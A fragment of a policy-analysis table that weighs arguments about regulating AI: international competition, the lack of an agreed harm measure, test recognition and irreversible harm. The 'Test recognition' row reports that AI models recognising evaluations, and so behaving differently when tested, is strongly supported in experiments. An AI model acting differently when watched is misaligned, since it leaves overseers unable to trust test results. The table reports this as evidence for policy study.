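| Competition between countries | Weakens it for a halt by one country, with little effect on tests and reports | Moderate: the rivalry is real, but American policy on chips has been inconsistent |
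| No agreed measure of harm | Weakens it for numerical limits, strengthens it for collecting incident data | Strong: bills rely on cost, revenue or estimated damage |
| Test recognition | Weakens it for approval based on tests alone, strengthens it for monitoring and inspection | Strong in experiments, but its effect in real use is uncertain |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Strengthens it greatly if such harm is likely | Weak on likelihood: the case rests on argument and expert opinion |
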